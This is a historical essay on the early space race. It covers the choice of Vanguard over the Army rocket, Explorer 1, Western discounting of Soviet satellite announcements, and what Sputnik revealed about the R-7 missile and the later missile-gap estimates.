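Walter McDougall, who in 1985 revealed the overflight policy from declassified National Security Council papers, suspected a larger purpose behind this preference. A research rocket would make the first satellite look more innocent than a missile would, and he speculated that the policy had strongly influenced the Stewart Committee's decision, or even settled it in advance. Popular histories have since presented this as fact. Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space*, for instance, describes the IGY as a "fig leaf" for reconnaissance that von Braun's missile would have made "a little too transparent", but offers no evidence that anyone on the committee reasoned this way.

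The committee's papers list nine factors, including payload, tracking, growth potential and delay to military projects, but not overflight. The closest factor is "broad national interest", by which members seem to have meant a successful launch that did not disturb the missile programs or cost more than Congress would accept. The historian Michael Neufeld, working from records declassified after McDougall wrote, concluded that overflight had little or no influence. He also found that the decision was even closer than earlier accounts suggested. On 16 August 1955 Quarles argued in his own policy committee for using the Army's rocket to launch the Laboratory's satellite, and almost overturned the choice of Vanguard.

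That is strong evidence against McDougall's argument, because Quarles had drafted the satellite policy and cared about the precedent as much as anyone. He evidently thought that a satellite launched on a modified weapon could still set that precedent. The same assumption was already present in NSC 5520, which proposed using rocket parts from missile programs.

The papers don't establish what each member privately wanted. NASA's account of the committee relies partly, according to its source notes, on letters and interviews from the 1960s, when the participants already knew the outcome. Members who preferred a civilian-looking project would have served the overflight policy even if they had never heard of it. So McDougall may well be right that the choice suited the policy, but there is little evidence that the policy caused it.

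McDougall also speculated that the administration knowingly risked letting the Soviet Union go first, a theory that few historians have accepted. The Space Review's *Sputnik's effect on Vanguard* disputes it using the recollections of the project's engineers. One of them, Martin Votaw, recalled that the staff had worked paid overtime from the beginning. But engineers at the Laboratory were unlikely to have known whether the White House had accepted such a risk, so the policy papers of 1955 are better evidence against the theory.

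### A Navy project on an Air Force range

Vanguard's purpose and much of its staff were civilian. The astronomer John Hagen directed it, and the US National Committee's panels chose the experiments. But the Laboratory belonged to the Navy. NASA's *Getting the Launch Program Started* records that the Laboratory and the Martin Company agreed on little at their first contract talks in August 1955, except that most parts of the rocket would be "Confidential", a lower grade than secret. The Pentagon's security reviewers had to clear anything meant for the public.

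Much of the technology also came from military work. The Laboratory had worked out both versions of its launch vehicle in 1954, while studying guided missile re-entry for the Air Force. Minitrack grew out of a system that Rosen's group had built to test ballistic missile guidance on the Viking. For the third stage, the Laboratory turned first to a company developing a motor for the Army at Redstone Arsenal. In *Project Vanguard*, the budget director, Percival Brundage (1957), told Eisenhower that the project had "all the elements of a guided missile development program" and that the Central Intelligence Agency had contributed $2.5 million.

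The project also had to launch from a missile base. Spent stages from a launch at White Sands would have endangered populated areas, so the Laboratory asked to use the Air Force's range at Cape Canaveral in Florida. The only launch facility there that it could adapt in time was used for the Redstone, and the Army's representative said it would not be available. The Air Force would not pay for a new one. Its safety rules also required devices to shut down or destroy the rocket in flight, which added weight to a vehicle with very little margin for it.

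The rule against interference barred Vanguard from taking resources from missile programs but did not protect it from losing resources to them. In September 1955, within days of signing the satellite contract, the Laboratory learned that Martin had won the Air Force contract for the airframe of the Titan ICBM. Martin sent most of its best engineers to Denver to start work on Titan, which would need about 1,000 designers and engineers, compared with about 300 for Vanguard. NASA leaves open how much this slowed the satellite, but says it damaged the Laboratory's trust in its contractor.

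Cost estimates rose from the start. The government approved the project expecting it to cost $15 million to $20 million. The Laboratory raised its estimate to $28.8 million in September 1955, before signing a contract for the rocket. By January 1957 the figure was $83.6 million, and by April it was $110 million for six launches, from which the Defense Department expected at least one satellite. Brundage warned that the total might reach $150 million to $200 million. He doubted that the government would have approved the project, at least on a crash basis, if it had known the cost.

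Part of the reason was that nobody had built a multistage rocket to reach orbit before, and early planners had assumed that they could borrow launch facilities, radar and other expensive equipment for free. The civilian label also left it unclear whether the Defense Department or the National Science Foundation should pay, and Brundage said that "each is quite prepared to have the other do so." The department considered Vanguard a Foundation project, while the Foundation held the department responsible for the rocket.

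### The rocket the Army kept

Von Braun's team lost the satellite project but found another use for its rocket. In November 1955 the Pentagon approved Jupiter, an Army missile with a range of 1,500 miles, and von Braun needed a way to test its nose cone. He got permission to build twelve test vehicles called Jupiter-C. Time's *SPACE* described them as almost the same modified Redstones he had proposed for the satellite.

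The first one flew from Cape Canaveral on 20 September 1956. Shortly before launch, von Braun's commander, Major General John Medaris, telephoned him and ordered him to check in person that the fourth stage was not live. It was a dummy, and the other three stages carried the rocket to a height of 682 miles and a distance of more than 3,300 miles. Popular Science's *The Interservice Rivalry that Delayed America's First Satellite Launch* gives the top speed as 13,000 miles per hour, or about 3.6 miles per second. Reaching orbit required 4½ to 5 miles per second, and a working fourth stage was supposed to provide the difference.

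Invention & Technology attributes the order to the overflight policy. A simpler explanation is that the Navy, not the Army, had the assignment. The flight proved the three lower stages, but the Army had not yet shown that it could launch a satellite. A live fourth stage might have failed, and the Minitrack network that could have confirmed an orbit was still incomplete in mid-1957. A launch that September would also have come nine months before the IGY began, so would have lacked the international sponsorship the government wanted.

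After Sputnik 1, von Braun told Neil McElroy, the incoming Secretary of Defense, that the Army could launch a satellite in 60 days. Medaris thought 90 days was safer. McElroy did not order the Army to prepare two Jupiter-Cs as a backup until 8 November, five days after the Soviet Union launched the much heavier Sputnik 2. The government had therefore accepted launching a satellite on a military missile before Vanguard failed.

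On 6 December 1957, the Navy first tested a complete Vanguard, with a three-pound satellite on board. The rocket rose a few feet, lost thrust, fell back and exploded on live television. On 31 January 1958, 84 days after McElroy's order, a Jupiter-C put Explorer 1 into orbit. When the order came on 8 November, the Army already had a suitable rocket in storage, and Medaris had told von Braun to quietly begin preparing it the day after Sputnik 1. Lang (2018), an Army account in *SMDC History*, adds that von Braun had spent months in "silent coordination" with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Van Allen.

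Explorer 1 combined the Army's rocket with a scientific package from the Vanguard program, which is close to what Furnas had wanted and Quarles had argued for in August 1955. Van Allen's cosmic-ray experiment had a tape recorder to store readings between ground stations, but Explorer spun too fast for it, and engineers left it out because there was no time to solve the problem. NASA's *The National Academy of Sciences and the Scientific Harvest, 1957-1959* reports that about 85 percent of the signals were lost because, without the recorder, ground stations could receive them only when the satellite was passing overhead. Adapting the experiment cost about $161,200, more than the $106,375 originally allotted to build it. The Army flew a version with a recorder on Explorer 3 in March.

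On General Simon's schedule, the Army, if chosen in 1955, could have launched a satellite in January 1957, a year before Explorer 1 and nine months before Sputnik. Simon was arguing for his own rocket, but the Jupiter-C flight of 1956 makes his date believable. So the decision probably delayed the first American satellite by about a year and lost the United States a good chance of being first.

In return, the missile programs kept their engineers and launch pads. The scientists gained a radio tracking network and room for more instruments than Orbiter had first offered. They gained much less openness about the rocket, since most of its parts were still classified. The legal precedent turned out not to need a research rocket, because no government objected when a modified missile launched Explorer 1. But by then two Soviet satellites had passed over most of the world. Other governments might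 have reacted differently to an American satellite launched on an Army missile in January 1957, when it would have been the only one in orbit.

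## What Soviet officials announced before Sputnik and why it was discounted

Sputnik was the first artificial satellite, and Soviet officials had been saying publicly for almost four years that one was possible or on its way. On 27 November 1953 Aleksandr Nesmeyanov, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, said in a speech in Vienna that it was now feasible to reach the Moon and "to create an artificial satellite of the earth". Pravda reported the speech the next day, according to Walsh. Nesmeyanov did not mention a date, a design or a rocket. The Soviet government did not order the R-7, the ICBM that would launch Sputnik, until the following May.

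The order went to Sergei Korolev, who ran a missile design bureau outside Moscow and had wanted to explore space since the 1930s. Six days later he sent the government a secret memorandum by Mikhail Tikhonravov, an engineer at a military research institute. *Memorandum on an Artificial Earth Satellite* (Tikhonravov, 1954) proposed starting with a "simplest satellite", an automatic device with scientific instruments and a radio that would orbit between 170 and 1,100 kilometers up. The government let the two men study the idea but did not approve a satellite. For the next few years, most of those who spoke publicly about a Soviet satellite were not working on it.

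### An announcement ahead of the program

On 16 April 1955 a Moscow evening newspaper reported that the Academy had set up a commission on space travel under Leonid Sedov, a specialist in gas dynamics. One of its first tasks was "to organize work concerning building an automatic laboratory for scientific research in space". The report was more definite than Nesmeyanov's speech, but it exaggerated what the commission could do. *Sputnik remembered* (Siddiqi, 2017) describes the commission as little more than a front for scientists who wrote articles about space, with no authority to develop a satellite. Korolev encouraged such articles because he was trying to win over his own government, and attention from abroad helped.

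He got that attention when the New York Times and the Washington Post wrote about the commission. According to Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (2017), an article in the CIA's own journal, the agency also reported the commission five days after the announcement, describing it as a group that would study theoretical problems. Siddiqi thinks American anxiety about a Soviet launch was one of the lesser reasons for the White House announcement of 29 July.

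Sedov was in Copenhagen for an astronautical congress when that news arrived. On 2 August he invited about 50 journalists to the Soviet embassy and told them that he thought a satellite could be launched within two years, and that the Soviet project would be carried out "in the near future", although no such project existed. In an earlier essay, *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year*, Siddiqi suggests that Sedov was probably acting on a cue from Moscow, but he finds no satellite that had been approved when Sedov spoke.

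Korolev then used the American plan to get his own approved. He sent Khrushchev and Bulganin a letter with a folder of translated American press articles about it, and on 8 August the leadership agreed to a satellite. According to Popular Science's *How the Stage was Set for the Satellite Race*, few people had believed Sedov. They were right to doubt him on the day he spoke, but the project was approved within a week. Outsiders could not tell from later Soviet statements that it had been.

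### A committee without a satellite

American scientists put their questions to the Soviet IGY committee, which could tell them very little. Bulkeley explains in *Sputniks*, the satellite chapter of his study, that the committee and Sedov's commission had equal rank within the Academy and worked separately for more than a year. Neither controlled the satellite. Korolev was responsible for the rocket, and Mstislav Keldysh, an applied mathematician with long experience of secret weapons work, led the effort to choose the experiments.

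Korolev planned to launch before the IGY began. On 30 August 1955 he told a meeting at the Academy that the first launches could take place between April and July 1957. The Americans had promised a satellite during the IGY, so an earlier launch would guarantee that the Soviet Union came first. This made the Soviet satellite more a rival to the IGY's satellite program than a part of it, and the IGY committee had little say in the Soviet project.

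Lyubovtseva and colleagues include missiles and artificial satellites among the committee's sections, but Bulkeley looked for this group in the archives and found no evidence that it ever did anything. In January 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched two satellites, the committee's president, the metallurgist Ivan Bardin, signed a version of the Soviet IGY program that didn't mention rockets or satellites.

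The delegates the committee sent abroad therefore often had nothing to say. Two Soviet observers sat silently through CSAGI's discussion of rockets and satellites in Brussels on 10 September 1955, when Keldysh's group had barely started work. Secrecy also limited what people who knew about the project could say. According to *Sputnik remembered*, Korolev told his fellow designers in July 1956 that "major scientists", rather than direct participants, should describe the project at international conferences. Bardin complained to the party leadership about the secrecy rules, and the government reluctantly allowed him and others to talk about a satellite in very general terms.

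### Barcelona and the lighter satellite

CSAGI met next in Barcelona in September 1956, where Lloyd Berkner had arranged a symposium on satellites, partly to draw the Russians out. The Soviet committee requested visas for two physicists who studied the upper atmosphere with rockets, but neither came. On 11 September Bardin announced that the Soviet Union would launch a satellite as part of the IGY, but gave no details. The Americans proposed that all IGY satellites transmit on 108 megahertz, the frequency they had chosen for their own. Bardin's small delegation, which had trouble with the language, could not comment.

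Van Allen, however, told Walsh in 2000 that the Soviet delegation, like the American one, had presented its satellite plans in Barcelona, and in "great detail". The eyewitness accounts that Bulkeley consulted do not support this, and a CIA summary written within weeks of the meeting called the Soviet remarks at recent conferences, including Barcelona, "noncommittal". The earlier evidence is more reliable, because Van Allen was speaking 44 years after the meeting and may have confused it with a later one.

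On 25 September, two weeks after Bardin spoke, Korolev signed a secret report detailing the planned satellite, known as Object D. Nebraska Studies' *Reporting the Space Race* reprints the report in translation. The satellite would weigh about 1,250 kilograms and study cosmic rays, magnetic fields, solar radiation and the survival of animals in orbit. Korolev's engineers had already worked out how many minutes a day it would spend over North America (124). The largest satellite in the American plans weighed less than a fiftieth as much.

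But suppliers delivered parts for Object D late, some of the parts did not fit, and in ground tests the R-7's engines got too little thrust from their fuel to lift such a heavy satellite. Korolev had also heard a garbled report that the Army's Jupiter-C flight of 20 September was a failed attempt to reach orbit. In November Tikhonravov asked him, "What if we make the satellite a little lighter and a little simpler?"

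On 5 January 1957 Korolev asked the government for permission to launch two satellites of 40 to 50 kilograms each between April and June. Keldysh opposed the change. He had committed the Academy's resources to Object D and did not want to tell his scientists that it would no longer fly first. One of Korolev's engineers called the new design "nonsense and a disgrace to the design bureau". The government approved it on 15 February and postponed Object D to April 1958. The finished satellite was a polished sphere 58 centimeters across, with two radio transmitters inside. It weighed 83.6 kilograms, including 51 kilograms for the batteries and their housing.

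The February decree let the Academy publicize satellites in general but forbade it to disclose anything about the launch vehicle. Early in 1957 a Soviet physics journal published a long two-part article on the research scientists planned to do by satellite. It fully and accurately described Object D, which became the third Soviet satellite. A Western reader who thought it described the first would have expected a large observatory that was still far from ready.

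### What the Americans received in the summer of 1957

On 2 June the New York Times reported on its front page that Nesmeyanov had said the rockets and instruments for a Soviet satellite were complete. The R-7 had not yet flown successfully, and its first three test launches, between May and July, all failed.

That same month the geophysicist Vladimir Belousov brought the long-awaited Soviet program for rockets and satellites to a CSAGI meeting in Brussels. Richard Porter, who chaired the US National Committee's satellite panel, listed twelve points on his copy under the words "They have not said:- and we have", including the launch sites, the tracking systems and the instruments. Secrecy about the launch vehicle may explain why the program omitted the launch sites, but it hardly explains the lack of information about instruments, since the physics journal had just published the research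 plans for Object D.

Porter's list shows why the announcements were so easy to discount. A government with no satellite could have issued the same program, and nobody abroad could have shown that it was bluffing. Other people can look for a launch site or ask whether a tracking method would work. Without such details, even a true announcement is hard to tell from a boast. Soviet promises were also vague about timing. Sedov had promised a satellite "in the near future" in August 1955, before he had a project. On 17 September 1957, at a Moscow celebration of the centenary of the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, Korolev promised one "in the nearest future". He was 17 days from launching it, but his audience did not know what his job was.

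Soviet engineers did publish details of the satellite's radio signals that summer, because the country had few professional observation posts and they needed help with tracking. Korolev had the details passed to the amateur radio clubs of DOSAAF, a paramilitary organization. DOSAAF's magazine *Radio*, with a circulation of about 200,000, printed them between June and August. Readers learned that the satellite would transmit at 20 and 40 megahertz, how its signals might travel through the upper atmosphere, and how to record and report them, but not what it looked like or when it would fly. More than two dozen clubs from the Baltic to the Pacific received special equipment and practiced on test signals from an aircraft.

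Western specialists on the Soviet Union overlooked this information, although anyone with a short-wave receiver could have prepared to check it. They were interested in Soviet writing about space. *Behind the Sputniks* (Krieger, 1957), written for the Rand Corporation, surveyed Soviet work on everything from satellites to atomic aircraft. But Soviet newspapers and magazines had printed several hundred articles about space travel since 1953, most of them with no solid information, and a hobby magazine was an unlikely place to find any.

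On 16 August Bardin also sent the frequencies directly to the Americans, in a letter to Berkner. The letter reached Washington, but nobody passed its contents to Porter's panel, which urgently needed them, and historians have never found out why. A copy went to the Royal Society in London. British scientists saw at once that the Soviet frequencies differed from the American one and wrote to Washington about this before the end of August, but Bulkeley says their warning had no effect either. The IGY's official manual on rockets and satellites later reprinted all the other Soviet satellite information sent out before the launch, but omitted this letter. Bulkeley suspects that the editors found the letter embarrassing.

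The Soviet committee had supplied a precise and correct fact through the proper channel seven weeks before the launch, and the American side lost it. The committee was therefore not to blame for the most damaging gap in American knowledge.

### The week in Washington

On 20 September the commission in charge of the launch chose 6 October as the date and decided to say nothing until the satellite had completed an orbit. Ten days later a CSAGI conference on rockets and satellites opened in Washington. In *The Academy of Sciences Stakes a Claim*, Homer Newell describes a mood of anticipation. The Soviet delegation included Sergei Poloskov, one of the two physicists who had failed to appear in Barcelona.

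Poloskov caused a stir at the opening session by saying that they were meeting "on the eve of the first artificial earth satellite". He caused another by giving its frequencies, which were new to most of the Americans and which their tracking stations could not receive. Newell pointed out that adapting the stations would take time and money, and asked when the launch would be. According to NASA's *From Sputnik I to TV-3*, Poloskov dodged this and similar questions so deftly that the room roared with laughter, and he eventually joined in. Walter Sullivan of the New York Times later summed up the Soviet attitude as "We will not cackle until we have laid our egg."

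Meanwhile, Korolev, at the launch site in Central Asia, misread the Americans' plans, even though the United States had published far more about its program than the Soviet Union had. He had noticed that the American delegation planned to present a paper called "Satellite Over the Planet", and he concluded that they would launch a satellite to go with it. KGB officers assured him that this was wrong, but he moved his own launch forward by two days, to 4 October.

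On the evening of 4 October the delegates went to a reception at the Soviet embassy. Shortly after six, Sullivan took a telephone call from his newspaper, found Porter in the crowd and whispered, "It's up!" Porter had been convinced for days that a launch was imminent. The two men pushed through the ballroom to Berkner, an American, who clapped his hands for silence, announced that a Russian satellite was in orbit and congratulated his Soviet colleagues.

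The official statement in Pravda the morning after the launch gave the satellite's size, weight, orbit and frequencies, but almost no information about the rocket. It correctly noted that the press had already reported the plan to launch satellites for the IGY.

### Who was surprised

Van Allen told Walsh that Americans thought of Russia as a huge, primitive country that was short of refrigerators and cars. They had some respect for its army but thought its technology was far behind their own. The Soviet atomic bomb, built sooner than American officials had expected, was already evidence against this view. According to NASA, wishful thinking made some American scientists as willing as the public to discount Soviet claims.

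The government was much less surprised. In December 1955 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' formal joint judgment, said that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. The next estimate, in March 1957, moved the date up to 1957 and added that the Soviet Union would "probably make a major effort to be the first". Ryan and Keeley call Sputnik an intelligence success because of these estimates.

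American intelligence estimates concerned what Soviet engineers could do, and in a 1958 review the CIA admitted that it "had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite". Analysts had as much trouble interpreting Soviet public statements as everyone else. When Sedov suggested in April 1956 that the Soviet satellites might not be ready during the IGY, the CIA suggested in a memorandum that he might be admitting to difficulties or trying to make the Americans relax. That summer, analysts wrongly inferred from another Soviet remark that the launch would come from the Kapustin Yar missile range. On 5 July 1957 Allen Dulles told Donald Quarles that information on the timing was "very sketchy".

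Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, said in an interview years later that by May 1957 her unit had "everything there was to know", including a launch window from 20 September to 4 October. A colleague, Colonel Jack White, refused to circulate the reports because they came from Soviet sources. He told her that he didn't believe anything the Soviets said, and lost a bet with her for a case of champagne.

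She cannot be right about May, because in May Korolev still hoped to launch before the IGY began in July. But a CIA report dated 17 July quotes a Soviet scientist as saying "we will launch it this September or October", so she may well have had the right answer by midsummer. If White reacted as she remembered, he rejected a specific and correct statement for the same reason others had rejected the vague ones.

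Van Allen said that in his circles a successful launch was "pretty well anticipated", although no one knew when it would come. That is probably true of the specialists, and it fits Porter's behavior at the embassy. But the specialists had not acted as if they expected a launch that autumn. On 4 October the staff of Minitrack, the American radio tracking network, were still planning their first practice runs.

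## What Sputnik revealed about Soviet missiles

A physicist could estimate the power of Sputnik 1's rocket from the satellite's weight and speed, which Pravda published as 83.6 kilograms and about 8,000 meters per second. Until then, foreigners without access to secret intelligence had only the Soviet government's word that it had built an intercontinental missile.

### The R-7 and the August announcement

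Korolev's bureau designed that missile, the R-7, before Soviet physicists knew how heavy its thermonuclear warhead would be. In *Korolev's Triple Play*, Harford quotes the physicist Roald Sagdeev, later head of the Soviet Space Research Institute, as saying that the designers prepared for the worst case. They aimed to carry a warhead of about 5 tons and ended up with much more lifting power than the weapon needed. The R-7 had four boosters around a central core and burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. According to Siddiqi, the version that launched Sputnik weighed 273 metric tons, and its five engines produced about 398 tons of thrust.

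On 10 April 1957, Riabikov and Korolev (1957) told the party leadership in a secret report that the test range was ready and that 450 specialists had gone there in March. After failures that spring and summer, an R-7 flew about 6,500 kilometers on 21 August, from Central Asia to the Kamchatka peninsula on the Pacific. The rocket worked, but its dummy warhead did not survive reentry. RussianSpaceWeb reports that it broke up about 10 kilometers above the ground.

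The Soviet news agency TASS announced the test on 26 August, and Pravda printed the text on its second page the next day. The government declared in TASS's *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957) that the rocket had "landed in a specified region" and that it could now reach any part of the globe. The announcement did not mention the warhead's failure. The Russian Presidential Library's *The first soviet intercontinental ballistic rocket R-7 launched* still describes the warhead as having hit its target "with precision".

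The announcement drew little attention in the United States, and most who commented on it dismissed it. The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, ran the story under the headline *Russia Claims New Weapon* (1957). Readers had some reason to doubt the claim, because TASS had combined the news with a complaint about Western disarmament policy just before disarmament talks resumed in London.

American intelligence agencies were privately less skeptical. They judged on 18 September, in the CIA's *Evaluation of Evidence Concerning Soviet ICBM Flight Tests* (1957), that the Soviet Union had "probably" tested two intercontinental missiles, on 21 August and 7 September. They noted that work on a new 3,500-nautical-mile range had begun in 1955 and that earlier Soviet statements of this kind had usually been true. Apart from Soviet statements and the length of the range, they had no evidence of how far or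 how accurately the missiles had flown. Nothing in the declassified text suggests that they knew about the broken warhead.

### From orbital speed to a missile's payload

The speed of a satellite in a circular orbit is √(GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass and r is the distance from the Earth's center. GM is 398,600 km³/s². At a height of 500 kilometers, r is about 6,870 kilometers, so the speed is 7.6 kilometers per second. Sputnik's orbit ranged from 228 to 947 kilometers in height. The rocket released the satellite near the low point, where it was moving at almost 8.0 kilometers per second, so Pravda's figure was correct.

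A missile needs less speed than a satellite because its warhead travels only part of the way around the Earth. If one ignores the air and the Earth's rotation, the minimum speed is √[(GM/R) × 2s/(1 + s)], where R is the Earth's radius and s is the sine of half the angle between launch site and target, measured at the Earth's center.

| Flight | Speed (km/s) |
|---|---|
| Missile over 6,500 km, as in the August test | 6.4 |
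| Missile over 10,000 km | 7.2 |
| Satellite in a circular orbit at 500 km | 7.6 |
| Sputnik 1 at its low point | 8.0 |

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can therefore throw a heavier object across an ocean. The rocket equation gives a rough idea of how much heavier. The R-7's engines expelled gas at about 3 kilometers per second, so a rocket that stopped 0.8 kilometers per second short of Sputnik's speed could have about 30 percent more mass at the end of its burn (the exponential of 0.8/3 is 1.3). The empty stage makes up most of that mass and gets no heavier, so the payload can grow by far more than 30 percent. If an empty stage of 7 tons can reach orbit with 1.3 tons on top, it can carry almost 4 tons over 10,000 kilometers. This roughly agrees with Harford's figures for the R-7, about 1.5 tons to orbit or 5 tons over an intercontinental distance.

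Sputnik 1 by itself did not prove that the Soviet Union had an intercontinental missile, because a smaller rocket might have launched it. The satellite weighed 184 pounds (84 kilograms), and in 1955 General Simon had offered to orbit 162 pounds with an improved Redstone. A rival Soviet designer, Mikhail Yangel, studied launching a similar satellite on a modified intermediate-range missile and found that it could be done, though probably not in time to be first. The next two Soviet satellites were too heavy for such a rocket. Sputnik 2, launched on 3 November 1957, weighed 508 kilograms, and Sputnik 3, launched on 15 May 1958, weighed 1,327 kilograms, compared with 14 kilograms for Explorer 1, the first American satellite.

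On the first night, James Van Allen was aboard an American icebreaker bound for the Antarctic. He copied the announced figures into his logbook and wrote "Wow!" after the weight. In an entry that Walsh transcribes, Van Allen divided Sputnik's 184 pounds by the 22 planned for the Vanguard satellite. He reasoned that if the two rockets were equally efficient, the Soviet one must be about nine times as heavy as Vanguard (the quotient is closer to eight). He added, "Also guidance accuracy!"

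His method gave only a minimum weight for the rocket, because it assumed that the satellite was the heaviest the rocket could launch. Vanguard weighed about 10 metric tons at launch, so his estimate implied a rocket of about 90 tons. The real rocket weighed three times as much, because Korolev had used a very large missile to launch a very light satellite.

Foreigners also had to trust the announced weight. A satellite's speed does not depend on its mass. The effect of air drag does, but calculating the mass from it required knowing the density of the upper atmosphere, which nobody yet knew well. At a meeting of the National Security Council (1957) on 10 October, Eisenhower mentioned that a senior Soviet academician had told Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, that someone had misplaced a decimal point. If the real weight had been 18.4 pounds, Sputnik would have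 been lighter than the planned American satellite, and Van Allen's argument for a much larger rocket would have failed. The Council's members correctly saw no reason to doubt the CIA's figure of 165 to 185 pounds.

### What an orbit could not prove

A warhead has to pass through the atmosphere at several kilometers per second without burning or breaking up, and the August test had shown that the R-7's warhead could not yet do this. A satellite does not have to come back. GPS Daily explains that Korolev could still use the rocket to launch one because the powered part of the flight had worked. He replaced the warhead with a different nose section. The Soviet Union therefore put a satellite into orbit before it had a dependable intercontinental weapon.

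A satellite launch also requires much less accuracy than a missile strike. In the secret report of September 1956 that Nebraska Studies reprints, Korolev's engineers allowed for an error of 20 meters per second in the final speed. Sputnik's engines shut down a second early, and its highest point was about 80 kilometers lower than planned, which corresponds to a final speed about 20 meters per second too low. This hardly mattered for a satellite, but on a missile flight of 10,000 kilometers, each meter per second moves the point of impact by about 6 kilometers. The same error would have made a warhead miss by about 120 kilometers. The engineers had also taken 300 kilograms of radio control equipment off the satellite's rocket, so Sputnik's flight did not test the missile's full guidance system.

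Some American specialists recognized these limits at once. Martin Summerfield of Princeton University wrote in the magazine *Astronautics* that Soviet engineers had solved the problems of thrust, structure and guidance, "at least to the degree required for a satellite project".

An orbit proved even less about how many rockets the Soviet Union had. The flight of a single rocket could not show whether the country had ten more or could build hundreds.

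### The rocket, the site and the names

Soviet officials still kept the R-7's design secret, but they could not hide all of it, because its central stage had gone into orbit with the satellite. On 6 October Pravda printed a timetable of when people could see it, including times for Detroit and Washington. Three days later the paper published a long, unsigned description of the satellite by Korolev and other designers.

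The launch site's location was secret mainly from the public. Allen Dulles told the National Security Council on 10 October that the rocket had taken off from Tyura Tam and had at first followed the missile range toward Kamchatka. From this, the Council also learned that the satellite and the missile belonged to one program. Soviet officials later gave the site the misleading name Baikonur, after a town about 200 miles away, but the CIA already knew where it was.

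Instead of naming the designers, the Soviet press called Korolev "the Chief Designer of Rocket-Space Systems" and Keldysh "the Chief Theoretician of Cosmonautics". New editions of books on rocket history dropped Korolev's name, although he was allowed to write for Pravda as "Professor K. Sergeyev". Khrushchev said that secrecy protected the country and the lives of its specialists. Because of it, Korolev could not be interviewed or publicly honored for his achievement.

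Secrecy sometimes hindered the work. When the first attempt to launch Sputnik 3 failed in April 1958, pilots searched for the wreckage without being told what it was. Oleg Ivanovsky, one of the satellite's engineers, recalled that the pilots were ordered to look for anything unusual and not to "attract the camels".

### Whether the disclosure was unintended

Pravda's first report suggests that the Soviet leadership had not planned a demonstration of military power. On 5 October the paper placed the news partway down the right-hand column of its front page, under the heading "Tass Report". The next day it gave almost the whole front page to the satellite. The lead story came from New York and quoted congratulations from Joseph Kaplan of the US National Committee. The editors had evidently learned from the foreign reaction how important the launch was.

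Khrushchev seems to have discovered it in the same way. He later recalled that when he heard of the launch he congratulated the engineers "and calmly went to bed". Boris Rauschenbakh, a former colleague of Korolev's, told Harford that the leadership had considered it just another Korolev rocket launch. Both accounts were given long afterward, but they fit what the newspaper did at the time. They also fit the resistance Korolev had met soon after the August test, when members of the commission supervising the R-7's flights argued against launching a satellite.

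Other evidence makes "unintended" too strong. The Soviet government had announced the missile in August because it wanted other countries to believe in it. Korolev had argued in 1955 that a satellite would have "enormous political significance" as proof of Soviet technology. The statement of 5 October was modest, but it included the weight and speed that made the inference possible. Dulles told the National Security Council that the missile announcement, a recent hydrogen bomb test and the satellite formed a "trilogy of propaganda moves". He was speaking after Khrushchev had begun to exploit the success, so he probably overestimated how much the Kremlin had planned.

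Most likely, Soviet leaders meant to disclose that the missile existed but did not foresee that a scientific satellite would convince people when their announcement had not. The American policy paper NSC 5520 had predicted this effect in 1955.

After the first few days, Soviet leaders certainly intended the effect. By 9 October reporters were asking Eisenhower about Khrushchev's claim that missiles would send bombers to museums. Korolev told his staff that Khrushchev had called him to the Kremlin and asked for "something new in space" for the anniversary of the revolution, a month away. The result was Sputnik 2, which carried a dog and weighed six times as much as Sputnik 1.

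### Reassurance in public, doubts in private

At his news conference on 9 October, Eisenhower conceded that Soviet scientists had "a very powerful thrust in their rocketry". But he said he knew nothing of their missile's accuracy, and that nobody could judge its usefulness in war without knowing that. He gave little weight to the Soviet claim to have hit a target area, because "you can make target areas the size you please". He called the satellite itself "one small ball" and said it did not raise his apprehensions by "one iota". According to a reporter, Secretary of Defense Wilson had doubted the day before that the Soviet Union had an intercontinental missile at all. Eisenhower suggested that Wilson might have meant a finished weapon.

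His technical reasoning was sound, and the broken warhead in Kamchatka would have supported it if he had known about it. But he was asking the public to stay calm about a weapon when he did not know how many the Soviets had and could not discuss its tests in detail.

At the National Security Council the next day, Quarles said that Soviet skill in long-range rocketry was "even more advanced" than American officials had believed. Robert Cutler, the President's national security assistant, regretted that the United States had perhaps missed a chance to announce a missile flight of 3,500 miles. According to another copy of the record, when the council turned to missiles, Eisenhower said they might have to consider putting the programs under a single organization like the one that built the atomic bomb, an idea they had so far rejected.

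Eisenhower had also told reporters that the satellite never had the top priority he gave to ballistic missiles. The National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at 352nd NSC Meeting* (1958) records that within four months, by 22 January, he had placed the IGY satellites in the highest priority category, alongside the Atlas and Titan missiles.

### The missile gap

The satellites had shown how powerful Soviet rockets were, but the number of missiles remained secret, so American analysts had to estimate it. Before Sputnik, they had expected the first operational Soviet missiles in 1960 or 1961. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* moved the date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), which the CIA completed on 10 December, added a forecast of how quickly the force could grow.

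| Date of estimate | First 10 missiles | 100 missiles | 500 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Sputnik | 1960–61 | | |
| December 1957 | Mid-1958 to mid-1959 | About a year later | Two or at most three years after the first |
| 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961, or 1962 at the latest |

These were estimates of what Soviet industry could do if the government ordered it to. In the December estimate, the CIA (1957) argued that the government would give that order, because Soviet planners had probably long expected great military and political advantages from being first. In the 1958 estimate, which the State Department later published as *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the agencies admitted that they had no direct evidence of preparations for production and deployment. They explained in a footnote that they had chosen the figures of 100 and 500 arbitrarily, to illustrate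 Soviet capacity. Such qualifications were easy to overlook in a political argument. Democrats accused Eisenhower of letting the Soviet Union get far ahead in missiles, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

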